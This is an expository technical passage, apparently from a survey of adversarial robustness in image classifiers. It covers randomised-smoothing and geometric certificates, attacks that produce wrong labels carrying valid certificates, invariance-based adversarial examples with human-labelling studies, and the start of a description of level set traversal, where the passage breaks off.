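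### Votes over noisy copies

Both results build on randomised smoothing, which turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one, g, that comes with certificates. The program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with f, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. A small change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies, so it can't shift many votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how many. If the winning label has at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label has at most p_B, the label stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

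$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With a vote of 99% to 1%, it is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. With two classes, the classifier that loses the most votes when the image moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the image then brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, and the winning share falls to

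$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument requires no assumptions about f, so it works for a network of any size. But f must recognise noisy images, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that an ordinary network does this badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs with added noise.

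Nobody can compute the true vote shares of a neural network, so the program estimates them from a sample and allows for error. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the program can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% as they raised σ from 0.25 to 1.

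These radii are far too small to cover the changes discussed in earlier sections. Raising all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 is a change of Euclidean length 155. A ball of that radius would probably contain photographs of other objects, so no useful classifier could give one label to everything in it.

### Why blur, brightness and contrast are easy to certify

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) randomises the setting of the transformation instead of the pixels. To certify a classifier against blur, the program blurs the image by many random amounts and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal a single blur whose squared radius is the sum of the two squared radii. If an attacker blurs the image with squared radius α and the program then blurs it with a random squared radius β, the result is the original image blurred with squared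 radius α + β. The attacker has therefore only shifted the distribution of blur amounts. By an argument similar to the one for pixel noise, this shift can change only a limited number of votes.

For brightness, the formula for R applies directly, with σ now measuring random brightness shifts. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.4 on ImageNet, so certifying a 40% shift, which is one standard deviation, requires the winning label to get about 84% of the votes. When they tested shifts of up to 100 pixels using random shifts with σ = 20, certified accuracy was 0.0%, because by the same formula even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies covers only 3.8 × 20 = 76 pixels. With σ = 30, certified accuracy was 50.0%.

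Contrast and brightness together need one more step. Let the attacker add b to every pixel and then multiply by eᵏ, and let the program do the same with random values b′ and k′. The result is

$$e^{k'}\big(e^{k}(x+b)+b'\big) = e^{k+k'}\big(x + b + e^{-k}b'\big)$$

This is again one brightness change followed by one contrast change, but the attacker's contrast setting rescales the random brightness shifts by a factor of e⁻ᵏ. Li and colleagues therefore first bound how much this rescaling can change the vote, then apply a radius for the shift.

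On MNIST, Li and colleagues certified 97.6% of digits for contrast and brightness changes of up to 50% each. That range includes every rescaling that Zhang and colleagues applied to digits. The certification doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' attack, because the attack also changes each pixel by up to 0.3 after the rescaling. Li and colleagues certified some combinations that include extra pixel changes, but only up to a Euclidean length of 0.05, which is less than 0.002 per pixel when spread evenly over a digit.

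The algebra also assumes that pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A white pixel brightened by 40% becomes 1.4, which an ordinary image file would store as 1. This clipping loses information, so two changes no longer combine into one, and the TSS certificates for brightness and contrast do not cover clipping.

### Covering the gaps between rotations

Rotating an image by 15° twice doesn't give quite the same image as rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Scaling has the same problem. A vote over random rotations, like the defence of Engstrom and colleagues, therefore has no certificate unless someone also bounds this interpolation error. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) presents several ways to do so. According to Li and colleagues, however, that paper's ImageNet result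 (16% at up to 30°) holds only against an attacker who picks the angle at random.

TSS returns to pixel noise for rotations. The program rotates the image to N angles α₁ to α_N and computes an ordinary smoothing radius around each rotated copy. As the angle changes, the rotated image traces a curve through input space, and the certificate holds if the balls around the N copies cover the whole curve. Writing φ(x, α) for the image rotated by α, this requires

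$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert \phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i) \rVert_2 < R$$

where R is the smallest of the N radii, and the vote must give the right label at every αᵢ.

The left side involves infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues bound it from above. They measure the distance at many finer angles between each pair of neighbouring main angles, then add a margin to cover the angles they didn't measure. The margin depends on how fast pixels can change as the image rotates, which is fastest far from the centre and where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. The finer angles need no votes, which saves most of the computation. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 main angles with about 200 finer ones in each gap, so voting at all of them would have meant classifying noisy copies at more than 100,000 angles per image.

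### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table shows results for 500 ImageNet test images. Each smoothed classifier's true accuracy under the worst allowed change should lie between the first two figures. The last column is for an ordinary network, which scored 74.4% on unaltered images.

| Allowed changes | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
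| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
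| Blur (up to 10), shift (up to 10 pixels), brightness and contrast ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

For brightness, the certified accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack, so that classifier's robustness to this change is nearly known. The 19-point gap for shifts could mean either that the proof underestimates robustness or that the attack missed failures.

Certifying robustness to rotation or scaling lowers accuracy a lot. The pixel noise needed for rotation reduces accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2%, and the smoothed classifier is then hardly more accurate under attack than the ordinary network. Under scaling attacks, it is clearly less accurate. The ordinary network's scores could be too high, since it has no certificate and a better attack might find more failures. Still, a developer who expected only scaling would get more correct labels from the ordinary network in these tests,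 and would choose the smoothed classifier only if they valued the proof itself. Smoothing has a large advantage once the attacker can also change the brightness.

A vote over blurred copies of an image and a vote over noisy copies are different classifiers with different accuracies, so a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other. A developer who wants protection against several changes at once has to certify the combination.

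### Bounding the network's outputs

Verification methods, which need no vote, calculate limits on the network's logits over a whole range of settings and check that the correct logit stays the highest. The simplest method finds the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the rotation and lets all pixels vary freely between their limits. A single angle determines all the pixels together, so this includes many images that no rotation could produce. As a result, the limits on the logits are often too loose to prove anything.

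Mohapatra and colleagues avoid much of this looseness in Semantify-NN by writing the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. A change of brightness b and contrast c, including the cut-off at 0 and 1, becomes

$$\min\big(\max((1+c)\,x+b,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

which ordinary network layers can compute. The extended network takes b and c as its input instead of the pixels, so an existing ℓp verifier can check a small range of two numbers. This certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times as wide as converting the change into separate pixel limits did.

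DeepG, by Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta + \underline{B}\ \le\ g_x(\theta)\ \le\ \overline{A}\,\theta + \overline{B}$$

Here g_x(θ) is the value of one pixel after a rotation by θ. The program samples some angles and fits the closest line that lies below the pixel's value at each of them. The value could still dip below the line between samples, so the program computes the fastest rate at which the gap can change and lowers the line enough to keep it below the value at every angle. It finds the upper line in the same way and passes both to a verifier. Because the lines depend on the angle, they exclude many of the impossible images.

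This kind of certificate has no chance of statistical error and applies to the network itself rather than to a vote, but it is much harder to obtain for large networks. Li and colleagues report that for rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 10.6% of images, Semantify-NN at most 49.4% and TSS 63.6%. The networks were trained differently, so the differences between these figures don't reflect the proof methods alone. DeepG's result also depends on how finely the user divides the range of angles. In later tests on MNIST, it certified 86% of digits with intervals of 6° and 98% with intervals of 1°.

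### Wrong labels with valid certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for images that get a wrong label and a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the size of the change δ. It picks a wrong label t and maximises

$$-\bar{L}(x+\delta,\, t) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

The first term averages the loss over many noisy copies, so the attack pushes nearly all the votes towards t. The penalties keep the change hard to notice. C limits the average change in each colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises differences between colour channels. The resulting change is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can be large in Euclidean length and still look natural.

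Against smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack found such an image for every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the attack images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier didn't help much, as the attack images still averaged 0.65, against 0.60 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet, the attack images had smaller radii than the unaltered ones at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and at σ = 1, perhaps because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per image to save time.

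They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies robustness within ℓ∞ balls. At a budget of 8/255, the networks gave certified wrong labels to about 33% of the attack images, but certified correct labels to only 28% to 29% of unaltered images.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this refutes the proofs. As with the generated digits, a certificate around a misclassified image proves only that the images near it get the same wrong label. Certified accuracy on a test set is unaffected, because the tester knows the labels and counts a certified wrong answer as an error. The problem arises in deployment, where nobody knows the label and a user might take a large radius as a sign that the input is genuine. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and shows that an attacker can use certificates to find smaller adversarial examples. For example,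 the attacker could skip searching the ball that a certificate covers.

A brightness certificate wouldn't have stopped the Shadow Attack either, because it covers only a uniform shift, while the attack brightens some areas and darkens others. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to help the attacker, by proving that an adversarial example still fools the classifier over a range of geometric changes.

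### Larger models and cost per image

TSS usually took less than 200 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that rate, certifying 500 ImageNet images against a single type of change takes about 28 hours to 12 days.

Verification has become much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGV, which uses simple pixel limits but computes them fast enough to run during training. The paper also applies FGV to a network for autonomous driving. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's two lines but replaces its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table compares the three methods on networks without special training for rotation, using 100 images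 per dataset.

| Images and rotation | Method | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 98% | 211 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | 65% | 2,390 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | 23% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | 65% | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.7 |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. FGV does much better on networks trained for it, where it matched Super-DeepG's 63% on CIFAR-10 in about the same time. Even on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images than ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified fewer than one image in five for a rotation of 5°. Super-DeepG covers only classification so far, although its developers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify systems that detect runways.

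Smoothing is more practical for very large models because it needs only their outputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, and the model must run in full on each one. The method was also designed for classifiers, so a model that answers in free text needs an adapted version.

### Changes without a formula

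All these certificates require choosing the transformation and its range in advance, and the attacker must have few settings to vary. If 556 angles cover one setting, an equally fine grid over five settings has about 5 × 10¹³ points. The elastic attack described earlier has around 100,000 settings. Certifying robustness to turning an object in depth is harder still, because a single photograph doesn't determine what the object's other side looks like.

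Some methods replace the missing formula with a learned model. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a network to imitate transformations such as zoom blur and pixelation, then proves a bound for the imitation. Yang, Montague and Liu (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use text prompts to define changes in shape, size or style, and certify how far such a change can go before the model's label changes. Their method needs no extra images for each new change. In both cases, how well the proof applies to real images depends on how closely the learned version matches the real change.

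For changes that nobody has specified, there are only measurements, not proofs. Li and colleagues took classifiers smoothed for blur, shift, brightness and contrast and tested them on common corruptions such as fog, snow and frost at the highest severity. The certificates cover none of these corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for one trained with AugMix. On ImageNet, it was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix.

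## Changes that alter the true class but not the prediction

Changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5, but under a standard attack, a prediction of 3 still counts as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested such edits on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). One of their networks was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.4. On 50 digits edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched those of human judges only 12% of the time.

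### Different images with identical logits

The idea comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a reversible network F, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first few numbers, z_s, are the logits, one for each class. The rest, z_n, play no part in the prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues took z_s from one image and z_n from another, and ran the network backwards:

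$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as the first image, but it looked like the second. This worked for almost any pair of images on MNIST and ImageNet, so the logits captured only a small part of what people use to tell classes apart. The network was not a poor classifier, since its ImageNet error rate of 29.5% was close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. Gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, which is not reversible. (Later work connected such images by paths along which the confidence hardly changes.)

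Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, because minimising it requires a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use all of it. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. An ordinary ResNet made no training errors, but it mislabelled 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. They then trained the reversible network against a second classifier that was trained to predict the class from z_n, which moved information about the class into the logits. This lowered the network's error rate on digits without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

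None of these changes has a size limit, so the failures they reveal are hard to distinguish from ordinary misclassification. If a network labels an ordinary 3 as an 8, we could describe the 3 as an 8 that was changed into a 3 without changing the prediction. Any misclassified test image would then count as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider only changes within a size limit.

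### Two kinds of failure within a budget

Let o(x) be the true label of x, and suppose the classifier f labels x correctly. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of altered image x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε:

- A *sensitivity-based* example changes the prediction, so f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the true label stays the same.
- An *invariance-based* example changes the true label but not the prediction, so o(x*) ≠ o(x) and f(x*) = f(x). People must still recognise x* as a member of some class.

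This reference counts both sensitivity-based and invariance-based failures as adversarial examples, but a standard attack searches only for the sensitivity-based kind. A classifier that gives every image the same label would pass the attack on every image it originally got right. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to argue that testers need to measure both kinds of failure.

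The paper also gives a less extreme example, with points on two spheres that share a centre and have radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when it measures the distance from the centre. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true class changes, but the classifier measures the same distance as before, so its prediction doesn't change. Sensitivity-based attacks that stay on the inner sphere find no errors, because the measured distance there never exceeds 1. On the outer sphere, an attacker can make the classifier wrongly predict "inner" by moving a point so that more of its distance from the centre comes from the ignored coordinates.

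### Why no simple distance avoids both failures

For an image x with true label y, the smallest change that gives it a different recognisable class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

where ⊥ stands for images that people can't assign to any class. If a classifier's prediction is constant over a ball larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an invariance-based example. A smaller ball avoids this, but it may leave out images that people would still label y.

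Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is hardly visible.

If the distance isn't aligned, there is an image x₁ of the same class as x that is at least as far away as some image x₂ of another class. Any ball around x that contains x₁ then also contains x₂. A classifier that gives one label to the whole ball gets x₂ wrong, and training on a smaller ball provides no protection at x₁. A perfect classifier would label both images correctly, but requiring a constant prediction inside a ball can't produce one.

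A better distance would solve the problem, but the paper's Lemma 4 states that building a fully aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with such a distance could store one labelled image per class and give any new image the label of the closest stored image. This rule would never make a mistake, because the stored image of the right class would always be closest. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

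The lemma rules out a shortcut to perfect alignment, but imperfect distances, such as the perceptual distances described earlier, could still do better than ℓp norms.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues needed images of digits that people would label differently after a small change. Their method doesn't use the classifier under attack, so they could collect human labels once and test many networks on the same images. Researchers have made similar minimal edits to text, producing what are called contrast sets.

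The first version limits the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. Given an 8, for example, the program does the following:

1. It takes the training digits of all other classes and makes copies rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
2. It picks the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. This might be a 3 whose curves line up with the right-hand side of the 8.
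3. It marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters.
4. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8. With three clusters, this gives eight candidates.
5. A generative model scores how much each candidate looks like a digit of the new class, and the program uses these scores to choose one.

The last three steps remove changes that don't help alter the class, such as a slightly thicker stroke, and halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful edits changed an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the image.

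The simpler ℓ∞ version aligns a digit of a chosen class in the same way, then moves every pixel of the original towards it by up to ε. With ε = 0.4, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so new strokes stay darker than the old ones. One of the researchers also edited 50 random digits in an image editor that enforced the limit, to see whether a person could do better.

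Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the judges gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so they were reliable on ordinary digits. The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the automated search misses most of the class-changing edits that exist at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.3, even the handmade edits usually failed, so small increases in the budget can make a large difference.

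### How robust networks label the edited digits

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often various networks gave the successful edits the same label as people did. ABS, one of the defences, models what the digits of each class look like and picks the class that fits best. Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The second column below shows robust accuracy measured the usual way, against the original labels.

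| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ0 edits | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 edits | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ (0.3) | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 (2) | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network's predictions matched human labels most often in all three tests. The two networks that best resisted the standard attack at 0.3 failed to match the human label on every successful edit of that size. Only 21 edits succeeded at 0.3, so a single image changes the match rate by nearly five percentage points, but the pattern is similar for the other edits.

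Rounding explains the low scores of Binary-ABS. On a digit whose pixels are all close to 0 or 1, a change of 0.4 leaves almost every pixel on the same side of 0.5, so the rounded image is nearly identical to the original. Rounding therefore protects the network against PGD, but it also removes edits that people can see. The brightness cutoffs in Mądry and colleagues' network probably have a similar effect, since the first layer produces no output for a new stroke with a brightness of 0.3.

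Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger budgets improved robust accuracy as usually measured but lowered agreement with people on the edited digits. Even budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement compared with ordinary training. A network trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, where its accuracy was only 6%, yet it did worse than an undefended network on class-changing edits of 0.3 or more.

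### Why the certificate is still correct

The network with the proven 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4 was trained with the certification method CROWN-IBP. It gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automated edits of that size, so a standard evaluation would have rated it highly. But it agreed with the human judges on only 63% of those edits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones.

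These two figures mostly reflect how often people gave the edited inputs a new label, which was 37% of the time for the automated edits and 88% for the handmade ones. A network that always kept the original label would therefore agree with people about 63% and 12% of the time, as the certified network did.

The proof is still correct because a certificate covers only the network's predictions. Calling the result 87% robust accuracy also assumes that the original label is the true label of every image in the ball, and the human study shows that this is often false at 0.4.

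If an edit within the budget changes a digit's true class, a certificate guarantees an error, because it proves that the network's prediction stays the same. If the 50 handmade edits are typical, about 88% of test digits have such an edit. At least 87% of digits have a certificate, so at least 75% must have both, and the network is certain to mislabel the edited versions of these digits. Ghiasi and colleagues found large certificates around images that the network had already misclassified. Here, the network classifies the original digit correctly but mislabels an edited digit that the certificate covers.

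### How an over-robust rule can fit the data

If a network ignores changes that turn one digit into another, we might expect it to do badly on ordinary test digits too. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a simple model, reduced here to its two main features. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and people judge the class by its sign. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability

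$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}$$

and −z otherwise. Among all the inputs that people could label, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. But people who build datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which can make incidental features more predictive. Suppose k is 1.1 in the cleaned dataset. Then x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

Now compare two rules under an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99:

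- The rule "sign of x₁" is always right. The attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the prediction, so a standard evaluation gives the rule a robust accuracy of 0%. But the true class has changed as well, and the new prediction is correct.
- The rule "sign of x₂" is right 95.5% of the time on the cleaned data. The attacker can't move x₂ from 1 past zero, so its robust accuracy is also 95.5%. But the attacker can change the true class by moving x₁, and the rule then gives the wrong answer. The other 4.5% of inputs are wrong from the start, so the attacker can make the rule fail every time.

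A developer who chose between these rules by robust accuracy would pick the wrong one, and testing on more data from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ *overly robust*. They suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is one such feature in MNIST. This count helps identify 8s in that dataset and hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor guide to handwriting in general.

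A network can keep its prediction constant within ε of every training image only if no two training images of different classes are closer together than ε. MNIST may meet this condition. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited supply of digits prepared this way might contain none of the edited ones.

### Training against both failures

This explanation suggests that more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly, then altered with ℓ∞ noise. Moving the digits brings some closer to digits of other classes, which makes it harder to learn a constant prediction over large balls. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on edited digits, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

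Training on the edited digits themselves is more direct. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) created 500 edited digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program and asked ten people to label them. The researchers tested their networks on 100 handmade edits from the earlier study.

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Class-changing edits |
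|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD examples and edited digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example at once gave the best compromise, but the network still did worse than an ordinary one on edited digits and worse than a PGD-trained one under PGD. Each robustness figure comes from only about 100 images, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The labels also had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the PGD-trained network with the program's labels, its accuracy on edited digits fell to 28.0%.

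Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to avoid human labelling for colour images. Ordinary adversarial training works badly on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, where accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9% when they doubled the budget from 8/255. They attribute this to images that start to look like another class but keep their old label in training. At the larger budgets, their method alternates between two kinds of attack. One includes a penalty for perceptual change, which is meant to preserve the true class, and the network must keep its prediction. The other has no such penalty, and the network is trained towards the mixture

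$$\alpha f_\theta(x) + (1-\alpha) f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here f_θ gives the network's class probabilities, and δ̂ is an even larger change of the same kind. If the larger change switches the network's prediction from "frog" to "deer", the training target also moves partly towards "deer". Addepalli and colleagues report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. But the method uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, so it can't correct the network when a change that people would notice leaves that prediction the same.

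### Photographs at the usual budgets

One objection is that these results depend on MNIST and its unusually large budgets. A change of 0.4 per pixel is nearly 13 times the 8/255 that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the most common budget for CIFAR images. A developer could choose a budget too small to change the true class.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that they used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. They expect the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as robustness improves. They cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, which is another class in that dataset. They also cite CIFAR-10 defences that aimed for robustness at 32/255, where changes can turn one class into another. But each of these budgets is four times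 the usual one for its dataset. Their finding that MNIST networks lose some agreement with people even at small training budgets is a better answer, but it comes only from MNIST.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that changes of 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, can alter an image's true label. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of this size as imperceptible and therefore harmless to the label. Bartoldson's team trained a network that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, then examined the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each one. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. For about 280 of those (39%), most of the human labellers gave the same new label as the network.

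The standard evaluation counted these 280 or so images as errors, although the network's answer matched what people saw. The prediction changed along with the label, so they are not invariance-based examples, but they show that class-changing edits exist within 8/255 for nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the old label on all of them, which would be wrong. The true share could be higher, since nobody looked for class-changing edits to the other test images. It could also be lower, because the only human judges were three of the researchers, and CIFAR-10 images are small and often hard to recognise.

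*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples, from a check of an attack on the multi-resolution defence described earlier. The first version of the attack reportedly cut accuracy to near zero, but a programming error let its changes build up to as much as 160/255. With the changes held to 8/255, some successful attacks also seemed to change what people saw. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This evidence is weak because it covers only two images, and Fort, who chose them, helped develop the defence.

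On ImageNet, the best recent evidence concerns images outside the ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four networks trained at the usual budget of 4/255. For each pair of networks f and g, they searched a generative model for an image x that f would assign to class A and g to class B, by minimising

$$-\log p_f(A \mid x) - \log p_g(B \mid x)$$

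They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, while a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other judges at least 85% of the time.

The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and each person's answer had to match exactly one of them. The individual scores could have differed, but none of the four matched people's answers noticeably more often than the others. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that judged images as people do would have scored at least 85%.

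Their test of 17 other adversarially trained networks avoids this problem, since they didn't use any of those networks to create the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The study included only adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training raised or lowered agreement.

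## Very different images that get the same confident prediction

A classifier can also keep its prediction while an image turns into something completely different. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues changed a photograph of a goose in small steps until it looked like a Scottish terrier. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled every image along the way a goose, with very high confidence. A standard attack on the goose photograph would not reveal this, because it searches only for nearby images that change the label.

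### Walking at right angles to the gradient

Let p(x) be the confidence of a network in one particular class, such as "goose", for an image x. A level set contains all the images with the same confidence c:

$$\{x : p(x) = c\}$$

A superlevel set contains all the images to which the classifier assigns a confidence of at least c. A level set, where the confidence is exactly c, resembles a contour line on a map, but ImageNet photographs have 150,528 pixel values each, so the level set normally has 150,527 dimensions.

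For a small step v, the confidence changes by approximately the gradient times the step:

$$p(x+v) \approx p(x) + \nabla p(x)\cdot v$$

A small step v changes the confidence by approximately the dot product of v and the gradient. PGD steps along the gradient (or its signs) to make this dot product large. If v is at right angles to the gradient, the dot product is zero and the confidence stays nearly the same. The small change that remains comes from the curvature of the level set and shrinks with the square of the step length.

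The algorithm, called Level Set Traversal, uses such steps to walk from a source image to a target image:

1. It computes the difference Δ between the target and the current image x.
2. It computes the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss for the source label. This gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to ∇p.
3. It removes the part of Δ that lies along g:

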